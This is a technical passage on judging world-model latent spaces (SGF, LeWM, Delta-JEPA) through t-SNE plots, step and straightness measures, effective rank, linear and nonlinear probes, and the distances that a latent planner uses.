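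Another way to rule out visual similarity is to choose an environment in which successive frames look different. In *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning*, Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026) built a maze in which an agent that touches the right-hand wall instantly reappears on the left. The two positions are far apart in the image but one step apart in time. In one example, their model planned a route through that wall. If distances in the model's latent space reflected only appearance, planning would not have favored that route, though one example doesn't establish how often this works.

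A path can also be smooth because the latent encodes only the time since the episode began. Such a latent would produce a continuous curve in the t-SNE plot but would be useless for playing Pong. Colouring the points by the ball's position would show this problem. Highlighting several rallies in which the ball takes the same course would also show it, because an encoder that represents the game should place those rallies close together.

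### Distances that disappear from the plot

Even for a well-trained encoder, the plot cannot show how close successive latents are. Suppose we multiply every latent by a constant $C$. All squared distances grow by a factor of $C^2$, and the program compensates by replacing each $\sigma_i$ with $C\sigma_i$:

$$\exp\left(-\frac{C^2\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert^2}{2C^2\sigma_i^2}\right) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right)$$

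If training shrank all of Pong's latents to a thousandth of their original spread, t-SNE's neighbour probabilities would stay the same, and so would the possible plots. The plot would still show the same paths, even though the model would be close to complete collapse.

The last layer of SGF's encoder normalises each latent to keep the mean and variance of its 512 numbers stable, so the latents cannot all shrink to zero. They can still bunch together around some other point, and a t-SNE plot would not show this either, because t-SNE uses only relative distances.

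Jajoo and colleagues observed a mild form of such bunching. They trained an encoder by predicting future latents, with a slowly updated copy of the encoder providing the targets. The average cosine similarity between the latents of randomly chosen states rose during training, so the latents increasingly pointed in the same direction. t-SNE can miss this because cosine similarity can rise while the distances between latents stay the same. For example, the latents $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$ have a cosine similarity of −1 and are 2 apart. Adding 10 to the first number of each gives $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$, which have a similarity of 0.98 but are still 2 apart.

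*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) builds on the fact that adding the same constant to every *squared* distance also leaves the neighbour probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator of $p_{j|i}$ by the same factor.

This is a serious problem for judging temporal consistency, because t-SNE can produce exactly the same path whether the latent moves in small steps or jumps almost halfway across the space at every step. Suppose the latents of a rally lie on a straight line, with consecutive latents one unit apart, and a typical pair of latents from the whole episode is 20 units apart. A step is then 5% of the typical distance. Adding 100 to every squared distance can leave the t-SNE path unchanged, but a step becomes $\sqrt{1 + 100} \approx 10$ units and the typical distance becomes $\sqrt{400 + 100} \approx 22.4$, so a step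 is now 45% of the typical distance.

An exact construction of this kind may need $n - 1$ dimensions for $n$ latents, so SGF's 512 dimensions are certain to be enough only for up to 513 observations. In practice, random noise has nearly the same effect, because independent noise in all 512 numbers of each latent adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, varying by about 6%. In the example, this would scramble the order of the closest few neighbours but leave the broad path intact. Bergam and colleagues point out that ignoring such noise can be useful for seeing the structure beneath it, but here the dynamics model has to predict the noise too.

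### Clusters, gaps and outliers

Some theory supports the blobs in SGF's plot. Sanjeev Arora, Wei Hu and Pravesh Kothari proved that t-SNE separates clusters in the plot when the original clusters are compact and far enough apart. George Linderman and Stefan Steinerberger proved that such clusters shrink rapidly in the plot, but gave only a heuristic argument that they end up apart. So if the latents without the prediction term were in well-separated clusters, the plot should show them. Li and Mossel (2026) note in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* that these proofs describe the early phase, when attraction is exaggerated, and assume much stronger exaggeration than is usual in practice.

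Clusters that look well separated in a t-SNE plot may be barely separated in the original data. Bergam and colleagues prove that for any clustered data set there is another with the same possible plots whose clusters are as weakly separated as one likes. They measure separation with the silhouette score, which for a point at average distance $a$ from its own cluster and $b$ from the nearest other cluster is $(b - a)/\max(a, b)$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 10$, the score is 0.9. Adding 9,999 to every squared distance leaves the possible plots unchanged, but the distances become 100 and about 100.5, and the score falls to 0.005. They also built a weakly separated counterpart for a real data set of 2,638 cells. The clusters behind the blobs in SGF's plot may therefore be far apart or barely distinct.

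t-SNE is also very unstable when all distances are almost equal. Bergam and colleagues took 200 equidistant points and changed the squared distances between them by at most 1%. Different changes produced completely different plots.

This could affect LeWM, whose regulariser pushes latents towards an even spread in all 192 dimensions. If the latents were independent draws from that target distribution, the squared distance between two of them would average $2 \times 192 = 384$, with a standard deviation of about 39, so most pairs would be within about 5% of the same distance. Real episodes should be easier to plot, because neighbouring moments are related and the scene has few moving parts. But the closer LeWM comes to its target, the less useful most of the distances are for t-SNE.

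Li and Mossel prove an extreme case of this problem: when more than three points are all equally far apart, the best two-dimensional plot by t-SNE's criterion puts them all in the same place. Nearly the same happens with a large random sample from a high-dimensional sphere if the width $\sigma$ is fixed. Setting each $\sigma_i$ by perplexity, as is usual, weakens this effect because it magnifies small differences in distance.

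Their experiments with default settings are closer to how people usually use t-SNE. When they plotted 1,000 points from a circle, t-SNE drew an open curve. They say that adjusting the settings would easily close it, but a reader who saw only the first plot might infer a gap that doesn't exist. A break in a Pong path therefore doesn't prove that the latent state jumped.

They also sampled 1,000 points from two opposite caps of a sphere in 20 dimensions. The plot separated the caps correctly but lost the arrangement of points within each one. Similarly, a plot of Pong latents could separate play from the pauses between rallies but still scramble the frames within each rally.

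A check of temporal consistency should catch a latent that suddenly jumps far away, but t-SNE can hide such outliers. The neighbour probabilities of each latent add up to 1 however isolated it is, so t-SNE always pulls it towards other latents. Bergam and colleagues prove that in a finished plot of a large data set, the gap between an outlier and the other points is at most about 3.3 times the width of the rest. In their experiments, it was seldom more than 0.2 times that width. With data on 5,050 bank customers, 50 of whom had committed fraud, t-SNE mixed the fraudsters in with everyone else. Principal component analysis (PCA), which projects the data onto the directions of greatest variance, kept most of them apart.

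t-SNE can also hide clusters that exist in the data. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions and added a single point at the overall mean. The added point became the nearest neighbour of most of the others, and the two clusters vanished from the plot. SGF's Pong latents probably vary in far fewer dimensions, which makes this less likely, but the plot would still be worth repeating with a few frames removed.

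### Plots where the true layout is known

Maes and colleagues use t-SNE for a different purpose, to check whether LeWM's latent space reflects the layout of the scene in Push-T. They conclude that the latent space preserves neighbourhoods and relative positions. The simulator records where the agent and the block are, so a viewer can compare the plot with their true positions, which is a clear advantage over the Pong plot.

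The plot shows which latents are close together more reliably than it shows how distant groups are arranged. If states with similar agent and block positions appear together throughout the plot, the latents very probably have the same neighbours as the states. But t-SNE puts little weight on the arrangement of distant groups, so states from the top left of the scene may land next to states from the bottom right by chance. Bergam and colleagues cite work by Daniel Jiwoong Im, Nakul Verma and Kristin Branson, who found that t-SNE is better at revealing clusters than continuous surfaces, and a map of positions is a continuous surface.

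Pointmass is a simpler test because two of its four state numbers give the point's position in the plane. Jajoo and colleagues plot 10,000 of its states with t-SNE. Colouring each plotted state by its true position would show whether neighbouring positions stay together. The plot would not show the rise in cosine similarity, their paper's main concern. They measured that rise separately and found that penalising latents whose features are correlated or unequal in size prevented it, even at a weight of 0.01.

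### Measuring the steps directly

Two simple measurements answer the question that the Pong plot was meant to answer. One divides the average distance between successive latents by the average distance between random pairs:

$$R = \frac{\text{mean of } \lVert z_{t+1}-z_t\rVert}{\text{mean of } \lVert z_i - z_j\rVert}$$

If the order of the latents had nothing to do with time, $R$ would be about 1. The other measurement is the cosine of the angle between one step and the next, which Wang and colleagues use to measure how straight a path is:

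$$C_t = \frac{v_t\cdot v_{t+1}}{\lVert v_t\rVert\,\lVert v_{t+1}\rVert}, \qquad v_t = z_{t+1}-z_t$$

It is 1 if the latent continues in the same direction, 0 if it turns at a right angle and −1 if it turns back.

If four latents lie at $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$, $(2,0)$ and $(3,0)$, each step has length 1, and the six pairwise distances are 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, which average 1.67. This gives $R = 1/1.67 = 0.6$, and both cosines are 1. If the path instead zigzags through $(0,0)$, $(1,1)$, $(2,0)$ and $(3,1)$, each step has length 1.41 and the average pairwise distance is 1.90, so $R = 0.74$, and both cosines are 0. $R$ is high in both cases because, with only four latents, half of all pairs are successive. In a long episode with small steps, $R$ can be close to zero.

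These measurements distinguish the cases that looked alike in the t-SNE plots. When we added 100 to every squared distance along the straight path, $R$ rose from 0.05 to 0.45. The cosine fell from 1 to −0.49, because the change makes each step partly undo the one before. For latents drawn independently at random, the cosine is about −0.5, so even a value near 0 indicates some continuity.

Uniform shrinking changes neither number, because a change of scale cancels out in both. The two averages in $R$ therefore also need to be reported separately, preferably next to the dynamics model's error. A low $R$ is not always good either. If a latent encodes only the background, which stays the same throughout an episode but differs between episodes, its steps have length zero. Drawing the random pairs from many episodes would then give $R = 0$, the best possible score, even though the latent encodes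 nothing that moves.

It also matters whether the model was trained to produce a low score. One older method that Jajoo and colleagues describe trains its encoder to make successive latents similar and those of random pairs dissimilar. PLDM, a world model that Maes and colleagues compare with LeWM, penalises the squared length of each step during training. In either case, a low $R$ mainly shows that the optimisation worked. The Pong plot lacks a reference value, which an untrained encoder evaluated on the same episodes would provide.

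### Straight paths in LeWM

Maes and colleagues measured the cosine between successive steps while LeWM was training on Push-T. The paths became steadily straighter, although the loss has no term for straightness, and ended up straighter than PLDM's. Maes and colleagues find this remarkable because PLDM has a smoothness term. But that term penalises long steps rather than turns, so halving all the distances in the zigzag example would cut the penalty to a quarter and leave every angle the same.

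Wang and colleagues also found that predicting latents tends to straighten paths, and they offer a plausible reason. A latent that keeps moving in the same direction is easier to predict, so the prediction loss discourages abrupt turns. They then added an explicit penalty, $1 - C_t$, to the loss. For an encoder trained from scratch that keeps a grid of image features, the success rate with replanning rose in all four environments:

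| Environment | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Wall | 6.7% | 100.0% |
| U-shaped maze | 66.0% | 98.7% |
| Medium maze | 57.3% | 99.3% |
| Push-T | 70.7% | 91.3% |

The large gain in Wall reflects the low baseline as much as the effect of the penalty. Wang and colleagues call the success rates without the penalty abnormally low in the first three environments and suspect that the features had degraded. The benefit was also less consistent in Push-T. When the planner had to commit to its whole sequence of actions in advance, the success rate in Push-T was 71.3% without the penalty and 70.7% with it.

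Their theoretical argument concerns planners that improve an action sequence by gradient descent. They assume linear dynamics, $z_{t+1} = Az_t + Ba_t$, and call them $\varepsilon$-straight if $\lVert A - I\rVert \le \varepsilon$, so that without an action the latent hardly moves. The condition number $\kappa$ of the planning problem compares how sharply the cost curves in its steepest and shallowest directions, and gradient descent is slow when it is large. If $B$ is invertible, then for a plan of $K$ steps

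$$\kappa \le \kappa(B)^2\left(\frac{1+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\right)^{2(K-1)}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the second factor is about 5 for five steps and about 15,000 for 25. This is only an upper bound, and real dynamics models are not linear. LeWM's planner also samples action sequences instead of following gradients, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. But Wang and colleagues report that straightening helped a sampling planner too. *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning* (2026) reports that adding the penalty to LeWM itself made its paths even straighter and improved planning, more clearly in the cube and two-room tasks than in Push-T.

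That paper's program skips any pair of steps in which either step is shorter than $10^{-6}$, because the angle between them is undefined if the latent doesn't move. Pong's pauses between points would produce many such steps.

Pong also shows why perfectly straight paths are not always desirable. When the ball bounces, its vertical velocity reverses, so a latent that represents the ball's height along a fixed direction has to turn. A low cosine at that moment would suggest that the latent tracks the ball. Averaging the cosine separately for bounces and free flight would be more informative than one average for the whole episode.

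### Nearby latents can still lose information

Successive latents can be close together even as they lose information. Suppose an agent sees a key and then turns away. As the key leaves view, the latent may change gradually until it holds no trace of the key. The steps are short and the t-SNE path is unbroken, but the agent can no longer tell where the key is. Successive latents can also be far apart and still retain information. For example, a latent could store one fact as $(1, 0)$ on even steps and $(0, 1)$ on odd steps, with the signs reversed if the fact is false. Anyone who knew this pattern could always recover the fact.

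SGF's latent depends only on the last four frames, so it cannot contain anything that left the screen before the oldest of them, however smooth its path is. Robine and colleagues acknowledge that this limits SGF to environments with mainly short-term dependencies. In the Atari games they tested, a longer memory brought no clear benefit. When they used 12 frames instead of four, the average score over five runs fell from 14.8 to 12.6 in Pong, well within the variation between runs. In Boxing it fell from 83.9 to 35.3, a drop larger than that variation can explain. Games that keep nearly everything on screen are a poor test of whether a latent retains information.

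A small object can vanish from the latent while it is still in view. If the object accounts for 1% of the typical squared distance between latents, losing it moves the latent by about a tenth of the typical distance. That move is easy to mistake for an ordinary step, so neither a t-SNE plot nor $R$ would be likely to reveal the loss.

A separate decoder can reveal this kind of loss if it draws the latents of a whole sequence. The NE-Dreamer paper (2026) compares models this way, and its pictures show objects vanishing from other models' latents while the scene stays the same. Such pictures address persistence much more directly than a t-SNE plot does, because a viewer can see which object disappeared and when. An object may still be missing only because the decoder failed to draw it, so a probe for the object's position would be a useful second test. Plotting the probe's error against the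 time since the object was last visible would show how long the information lasts.

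## Which measurements detect collapse and missing task information?

A t-SNE plot can look the same after all the latents have shrunk towards a single point, and a decoder can produce a bad image from a good latent, so researchers also measure the latents directly. Statistics such as variance can detect collapse using only the latents. Checking whether the latents encode the ball's position in Pong also requires knowing where the ball was in each frame.

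### Variance and effective rank

The simplest check is to encode a few thousand frames and compute the variance of each number in the latent. In complete collapse, all these variances are close to zero. This check can miss dimensional collapse. Detecting that requires the covariance matrix, whose eigenvalues are the variances along the principal directions of the latents.

Effective rank condenses these eigenvalues into a single number. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, use a definition that Olivier Roy and Martin Vetterli introduced in 2007. They stack the latents as the rows of a matrix, compute its singular values $\sigma_k$, and take the exponential of their entropy:

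$$p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\right)$$

If the latents have an average of zero, each singular value is proportional to the square root of an eigenvalue of the covariance matrix. When $k$ singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is exactly $k$. Suppose a latent has three numbers, each with a variance of 1:

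| Relation between the three numbers | Eigenvalues | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated | 1, 1, 1 | 3.00 |
| Correlation of 0.9 between each pair | 2.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 2.18 |
| Identical | 3, 0, 0 | 1.00 |

The three cases have the same variances, so only the effective rank distinguishes them. But effective rank doesn't depend on scale, so dividing every latent by 1,000 leaves each $p_k$ unchanged. A nearly constant latent with a little noise in every direction can therefore still have full rank, which is why researchers need to measure both variance and effective rank. They also need to state which formula they used, because eigenvalues in place of singular values give 1.34 for the middle row.

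Garrido and colleagues trained 110 image models with five methods and tested them on 11 data sets. Within a method, models with a higher effective rank usually classified images better. They describe a high rank as necessary but not sufficient, and the VICReg model that did best on photographs of cars did not have the highest rank. They also advise against using rank to compare models trained by different methods.

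### Removing LeWM's regulariser

*Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* reports that LeWM's success rate dropped when it collapsed without SIGReg. The rate fell to 2.0% on Push-T, from 82.0% to 10.7% in Reacher, where a two-joint arm has to reach a target, and from 62.7% to 52.7% in the cube task. Random actions succeed 2%, 10% and 48% of the time in these tasks, so the collapsed models were hardly better than acting at random. In TwoRoom, however, the collapsed model reached 41.3% of goals, while random actions reached none.

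The planner's costs, which are squared distances to the goal's latent, help to explain the failures. Among random sequences, the highest cost was between 3 and 30 times the lowest with SIGReg, but only about 1.005 times the lowest without it. This narrow range alone need not make planning fail, because the planner uses only the order of the costs. But without SIGReg, the order also became almost meaningless. On Push-T, the rank correlation between a sequence's cost and its real final distance from the goal fell from 0.28 to 0.03. In TwoRoom it fell to 0.01, which makes the 41.3% success rate there hard to explain.

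A linear model predicting the state of Push-T from the latent had an R² of 0.90 with SIGReg and −6.14 without it. An R² of −6.14 means that the squared error on new frames was 7.14 times the variance of the state. Always guessing the average would have scored about 0, so missing information alone cannot explain the negative score. The linear model probably needed enormous weights to use tiny differences between latents, and these weights magnified noise in the new frames. A stronger penalty on large weights would probably have brought the score close to 0, which is what *LeWAM* found in its own version of the experiment. The negative score is therefore good evidence of collapse, but its exact size means little.

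### A higher rank is not always better

*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026) compared two reproductions of LeWM trained on TwoRoom. Their latents had effective ranks of 18.6 and 67.8, out of a possible 192, but were otherwise almost identical. Their average spreads were 1.004 and 1.009, and a linear model recovered the agent's position with an R² of 0.998 and 0.997.

Singh reported in the follow-up that when the goal was 100 frames away, the model with the lower rank reached 33 of 50 goals and the second model reached 13. Choosing the model with the higher rank would therefore have led to worse results on this test. The gap is too large to be due to the choice of 50 episodes. However, each model was trained only once, and the two runs processed pixels and actions differently, so rank may not be the cause.

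Singh suggests that the extra dimensions encode something unrelated to distance. This is plausible because the planner's cost adds up squared differences over all 192 numbers, so variation unrelated to the agent's position adds noise. TwoRoom's state is two coordinates, so a rank of 18.6 is already more than enough to represent it.

Effective rank can change without any change to the model's weights. LeWM's encoder ends in a small network with batch normalisation, a layer that divides each feature by a stored estimate of its standard deviation. In Singh's runs, the stored estimates were out of date. Recomputing them from training data raised one model's rank from 11.9 to 18.6 and the other's from 16.5 to 67.8. Without this correction, the two models would have seemed fairly similar. The weights released by Maes and colleagues did not have this problem.

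### Latents that vary but miss an object

In *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026) call an encoder *lazy* if its latents vary but omit physical information that the task needs. They trained a small version of LeWM on scenes in which an agent has to bring a red ball to a target without hitting a white ball. The red ball moves only when the agent acts on it, while the white ball moves by itself and bounces off the walls.

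Zhu and colleagues tested the encoder on pairs of frames by comparing the distance between the two latents with the distance each ball had moved. The rank correlation was 0.40 for the white ball and −0.0008 for the red one. When the target was four steps away, the planner succeeded only 1.1% of the time. Replacing SIGReg with a newer regulariser, VISReg, did not fix this failure in the encoder.

LeWM's loss favours varied, predictable latents, and encoding the white ball's position can make them so, whether or not they also encode the red ball. Similarly, on the DROID robot recordings, LeWM's latents encoded the room but not the moving arm. Variance, effective rank and SIGReg's own test could all have good values in such a model, because they measure only how the latents are distributed.

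Zhu and colleagues then trained the encoder together with a small network that had to recover information about both balls' positions from the latent. Success rose to 92.4%. The correlation rose to 0.43 for the red ball but fell from 0.42 to 0.33 for the white ball. Unlike LeWM's original loss, this fix requires knowing during training which objects matter and where they are.

The near-zero correlation shows that the red ball's position has little influence on distances between latents, but the latents could still encode it faintly. The same measurement gave 0.01 for LeWM in Reacher and 0.02 in the cube task, yet LeWM succeeded 84.8% and 66.4% of the time. Its Reacher latents must therefore encode the arm's state in some form. The correlation may miss the distances that matter most, because random pairs of frames are usually far apart and a planner depends heavily on distances close to the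 goal. A model trained to predict the red ball's position from the latent would show whether the position is missing or only faintly encoded.

### Latents that barely respond to actions

Even a latent that encodes every object is of little use to a planner if the predictions hardly depend on the action. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-JEPA*, argue that LeWM's loss does not rule this out, because neither of its terms directly requires different actions to lead to clearly different latents. They replace SIGReg with a small network $D$ that has to recover the action from the change between two latents:

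$$L = \lVert \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1}\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert D(z_{t+1}-z_t) - a_t\rVert^2$$

Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested a version that recovers five actions at once from the change over a longer interval. The second term also discourages complete collapse, since a constant latent would always give $D$ a difference of zero. With $\lambda = 0$, the model nearly collapsed. Giving $D$ only the difference instead of both latents raised success on Push-T from 76.5% to 89.1%. They believe that with both latents, $D$ can use cues in a single latent instead of the change.

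One test of how the dynamics model responds to actions in TwoRoom used 512 starting situations and changed only the last action. For each action $a$, the predicted shift relative to doing nothing, $\hat z_{t+1}(a) - \hat z_{t+1}(0)$, was averaged over all the situations. Delta-JEPA's average shifts were well separated in a two-dimensional plot and generally grew with the size of the action, while LeWM's overlapped and stayed close to zero.

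LeWM's predictions can depend on the action even if the average shift in the latent is near zero. If moving right shifts the latent one way in one part of the room and the opposite way in another, the shifts cancel when averaged. Averaging the *lengths* of the shifts and dividing by the length of an ordinary step would measure sensitivity to the action more directly.

LeWM's encoded latents, at least, contain information about actions. In Singh's first reproduction of LeWM, a linear model recovered the executed actions from the difference between two latents with an R² of 0.90. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a small network to recover the agent's movement from such differences, and the correlation was 0.958 for LeWM and 0.997 for Delta-JEPA. The gap was wider with a linear model, at 0.765 against 0.992. Delta-JEPA therefore seems mainly to encode movement in a simpler form, which may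 have contributed to its 100% success rate in TwoRoom, where LeWM reached 74.9% in their tests.

However, a latent can allow the action to be recovered and still lack information the task needs. A Pong latent that encoded only the agent's own paddle would do well on both terms of Delta-JEPA's loss but omit the ball. On Push-T, a linear probe recovered the block's position less accurately from Delta-JEPA's latents than from LeWM's (a correlation of 0.929 against 0.979), though Delta-JEPA planned slightly better.

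### Linear and nonlinear probes

The probes that researchers fit to frozen latents can be linear or nonlinear. A linear probe predicts a quantity, such as the height $y$ of the ball, as a weighted sum of the latent's numbers:

$$\hat y = w\cdot z + b$$

A nonlinear probe is a small neural network, usually with one or two hidden layers. If it can predict a quantity that the linear probe cannot, the latent encodes that quantity nonlinearly.

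A linear probe may score low because of how the researchers expressed the target, even when the latent contains the information. Suppose a latent stores an angle $\theta$ as $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$, which determine it completely. If all angles from −180° to 180° are equally common, the best linear probe explains only $6/\pi^2 \approx 61\%$ of the variance in $\theta$, because no weighted sum of a sine and a cosine rises steadily over a full turn. A nonlinear probe can recover $\theta$ almost perfectly, and so can a linear probe trained to predict the sine and cosine, from which the angle can be calculated.

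Maes and colleagues compared LeWM with PLDM, which also trains its encoder from scratch, and with DINO-WM, which uses a large pretrained image network. The table gives the correlation between predicted and true values, first for the linear probe and then for the nonlinear one:

| Quantity | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T: agent position | 0.974 / 0.998 | 0.955 / 0.993 | 0.977 / 0.999 |
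| Push-T: block position | 0.986 / 0.999 | 0.938 / 0.994 | 0.997 / 0.999 |
| Push-T: block angle | 0.902 / 0.990 | 0.745 / 0.972 | 0.979 / 0.995 |
| Cube: cube position | 0.997 / 0.999 | 0.985 / 0.999 | 0.991 / 0.998 |
| Cube: gripper position | 0.991 / 0.998 | 0.974 / 0.993 | 0.996 / 0.999 |
| Cube: gripper yaw | 0.124 / 0.213 | 0.056 / 0.117 | 0.828 / 0.917 |
| Cube: cube yaw | 0.062 / 0.164 | 0.061 / 0.106 | 0.176 / 0.304 |

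All three models encode positions well. On Push-T, the block's angle is also recoverable from all of them, but less directly from PLDM. The clearest gap is in the gripper's yaw, its rotation about the vertical axis. DINO-WM's score shows that the camera images contain yaw, so LeWM's encoder must have lost it or stored it in a form that the probe could not use. This agrees with the decoded rollouts, in which the gripper's orientation drifted. Poor yaw encoding may not harm planning much, since success in the cube task depends only on where the cube ends up.

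Correlation misses some errors because it ignores scale and offset. In Push-T, linear probes for the agent's position had almost the same correlation for DINO-WM and LeWM, but their mean squared errors were 1.888 and 0.052. The targets appear to be scaled so that always guessing the average gives an error of about 1. If so, DINO-WM's linear probe did worse than guessing the average, despite a correlation of 0.977. Its nonlinear probe had an error of 0.003. R² would have shown the linear probe's problem because it falls when predictions have the wrong scale or offset.

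### How far probe scores can be trusted

A compact latent can encode fine rotations under the right training conditions, although Maes and colleagues suggest that it has difficulty with them however the model is trained. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained PLDM with different settings and probed it on the same task. Their nonlinear correlations were 0.927 for the gripper's yaw and 0.904 for the cube's, compared with 0.117 and 0.106 in the table above. In their probes, LeWM again failed on the gripper's yaw, with a correlation of −0.100.

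LeWM's linear correlation for the cube's position also fell, from 0.997 in Maes and colleagues' experiment to 0.765 in the later one, while its score for the block's angle in Push-T rose from 0.902 to 0.998. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained for 50 epochs instead of ten and kept whole episodes out of the probe's training data. Probe scores from a single trained model therefore depend as much on that training run and the test procedure as on the method.

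Singh found that the measurement procedure alone can make two models appear different. During training, probes fitted to small samples gave an R² between 0.992 and 0.997 for one TwoRoom model and between 0.931 and 0.953 for the other. When Singh tested both finished models on the same 4,000 frames and corrected their batch normalisation, the difference shrank to 0.0006.

A high score also applies only to frames like those in the test. Singh first evaluated planning in a simplified, 32-pixel copy of TwoRoom that looked almost the same as the original, and planning did worse than random actions. The position probe had an R² of 0.99, but only because it was tested on real frames. Latents of the simplified frames were typically 61.0 units from the nearest latent of a real frame, whereas neighbouring real latents were 2.4 units apart. Measuring the distance to the nearest training latent needs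 no labels, and Singh now does it before every evaluation.

### Good probe scores from untrained networks

A linear probe can succeed even if the encoder has learned nothing. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) showed this in a simulation in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* They drew points from a square, turned each pair of coordinates into 256 numbers with a fixed random transformation, and passed these through an untrained network. When the network output about 100 numbers or more, a linear probe recovered both coordinates almost perfectly.

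This happens because a wide random network computes many nonlinear functions of its input, and a weighted sum of enough of them can approximate almost any smooth quantity. The latents of LeWM and SGF are both wide enough for this to be a concern. TwoRoom is especially close to the simulation because the agent's position is also two-dimensional. An R² of 0.998 for that position would therefore be more convincing if it were reported alongside the score of an untrained encoder.

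Training mattered more with real images. Kutluozen and colleagues drew cartoon scenes containing four people and two animals, and probed for their 12 position coordinates. The average R² was 0.88 for DINOv3, a large pretrained image network, and 0.33 for the same network with random weights. Part of this gap came from the probe, whose fixed penalty on large weights disadvantaged the random network's faint features. Choosing the penalty separately for each network raised the random network's score to 0.66. The animals, which were small like Pong's ball, remained much harder to locate from the random network's features.

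### Reverse predictivity, spectral concentration and transfer

A probe can score highly whether the quantities of interest make up most of a latent or only a small part of it. Kutluozen and colleagues propose three further tests to distinguish these two cases.

*Reverse predictivity* turns the probe around. A linear model predicts the latent $z$ from the known quantities $s$, such as the positions of the ball and paddles, and the score is the share of the latent's total variance that it explains:

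$$R^2_{\mathrm{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z - (Ws + b)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z - \mathbb{E}[z]\rVert^2}$$

If the latent has a total variance of 10, and the ball and paddle positions linearly explain 2 of it, $R^2_{\mathrm{rev}}$ is 0.2 even if a forward probe recovers every position perfectly. In the simulation, the untrained network's reverse score levelled off at about 0.2. A network trained to output the coordinates had a reverse score of 0.99 when training penalised large weights and 0.78 when it did not. The forward probe scored 1.000 in both cases. On the cartoon scenes, DINOv3 had a reverse score of 0.18, compared with 0.02 with random weights.

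A low reverse score may be unavoidable. With $r$ independent quantities, the score cannot exceed the share of variance in the latent's $r$ strongest directions. If SIGReg produced equal variance in all 192 directions, as intended, the two coordinates in TwoRoom could explain at most $2/192$, or about 1%, of the variance in LeWM's latent. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore also divide the score by this ceiling. A LeWM model that encoded position in exactly two directions would then score 1 instead of 0.01. DINOv3 reached 35% of its ceiling in one of the two drawing styles they used, and the random network reached 5%.

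*Spectral concentration* measures whether the known quantities account for the latent's strongest directions. The program finds the $r$ directions with the most variance, rescales them to equal variance, and averages the share of each direction's variance that a linear function of the quantities explains. If two quantities explain 90% of the strongest direction and 70% of the second, the result is 0.8. On photographs of faces with 40 labelled attributes, two pretrained networks scored between 0.15 and 0.17, and random weights scored 0.02 to 0.03. The measurement is less suitable for LeWM, because the closer SIGReg comes to its target, the more arbitrary the choice of strongest directions is.

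Both scores can be misleading. A latent scores low if it encodes the ball along a curve or with very little variance, even when the encoding is faithful. An untrained network can score high if nearly all its variance lies in a few directions. On two standard sets of synthetic images, random networks had higher reverse scores than pretrained ones, even though forward probes worked better on the pretrained networks. A low score is evidence that the chosen quantities don't dominate the latent linearly, but it doesn't show that the information is missing.

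The third test, *transfer*, fits a probe under one condition and applies it under another. Kutluozen and colleagues drew their scenes in two visual styles with the same arrangement of people and animals. Within a style, the average correlation was 0.91 for DINOv3 and 0.51 for the random network. When they applied the probe to the other style, the correlations fell to 0.65 and 0.23. DINOv3's representation of position therefore partly survives a change of appearance. They had to centre the latents of each style separately, and without further rescaling the R² fell as low as −58.8. The probe's predictions preserved the order of positions much better than their actual values.

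For a model of Pong, one could fit a probe on frames with the ball in the left half of the court and test it on frames with the ball in the right half. A probe that relies only on incidental features of the left half should fail this test. Success would be stronger evidence than a high score on randomly chosen frames, but not proof. In the simulation, the untrained network also passed a test outside the probe's training range when the network was wide enough, so this comparison also needs an untrained encoder as a baseline.

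## Does a latent that passes these checks support good decisions?

A linear probe recovers the agent's position in TwoRoom almost perfectly from LeWM's latents, yet LeWM misses more goals there than two rival models do. Its planner compares whole latents rather than using a probe, so good planning depends on useful distances between them, however much information the latents contain.

### How LeWM's planner chooses actions

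LeWM's planner looks for the action sequence whose last predicted latent $\hat z_H$ is closest to the latent $z_g$ of a goal image. The cost it minimises is the squared distance between them:

$$C = \lVert \hat z_H - z_g \rVert^2$$

Maes and colleagues search with the cross-entropy method (CEM). In each round, the program draws 300 action sequences from a bell curve, uses the dynamics model to predict where each one leads, and keeps the 30 with the lowest cost. The mean and variance of those 30 define the bell curve for the next round. After 30 rounds in Push-T, or 10 in the other tasks, the agent carries out the mean sequence and plans again from the new frame. Each sequence covers five predictions, or 25 environment steps.

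This search depends only on the order of the costs, so doubling every latent would change nothing. But a bad plan ranked among the best 30 pulls the next round towards it. The survey *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) therefore says that the distance between a latent and the goal's latent should approximate the *cost-to-go*, the effort still needed to reach the goal.

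A latent can encode a position perfectly and fail this requirement. Suppose an agent moves along a corridor and its position $s$ gives the latent

$$z(s) = \left(0.001\,s,\; \cos\frac{\pi s}{120},\; \sin\frac{\pi s}{120}\right)$$

A linear probe only has to multiply the first number by 1,000 to recover $s$ exactly. But these latents lie on a coil, and the squared distance between two positions $\Delta$ units apart is

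$$(0.001\,\Delta)^2 + 4\sin^2\frac{\pi\Delta}{240}$$

This comes to 2.00 at 60 units, 4.01 at 120 and 2.03 at 180. The planner would score a position 180 units from the goal almost as well as one 60 units away, and would rate both better than one 120 units away.

### Equal probe scores, unequal planning

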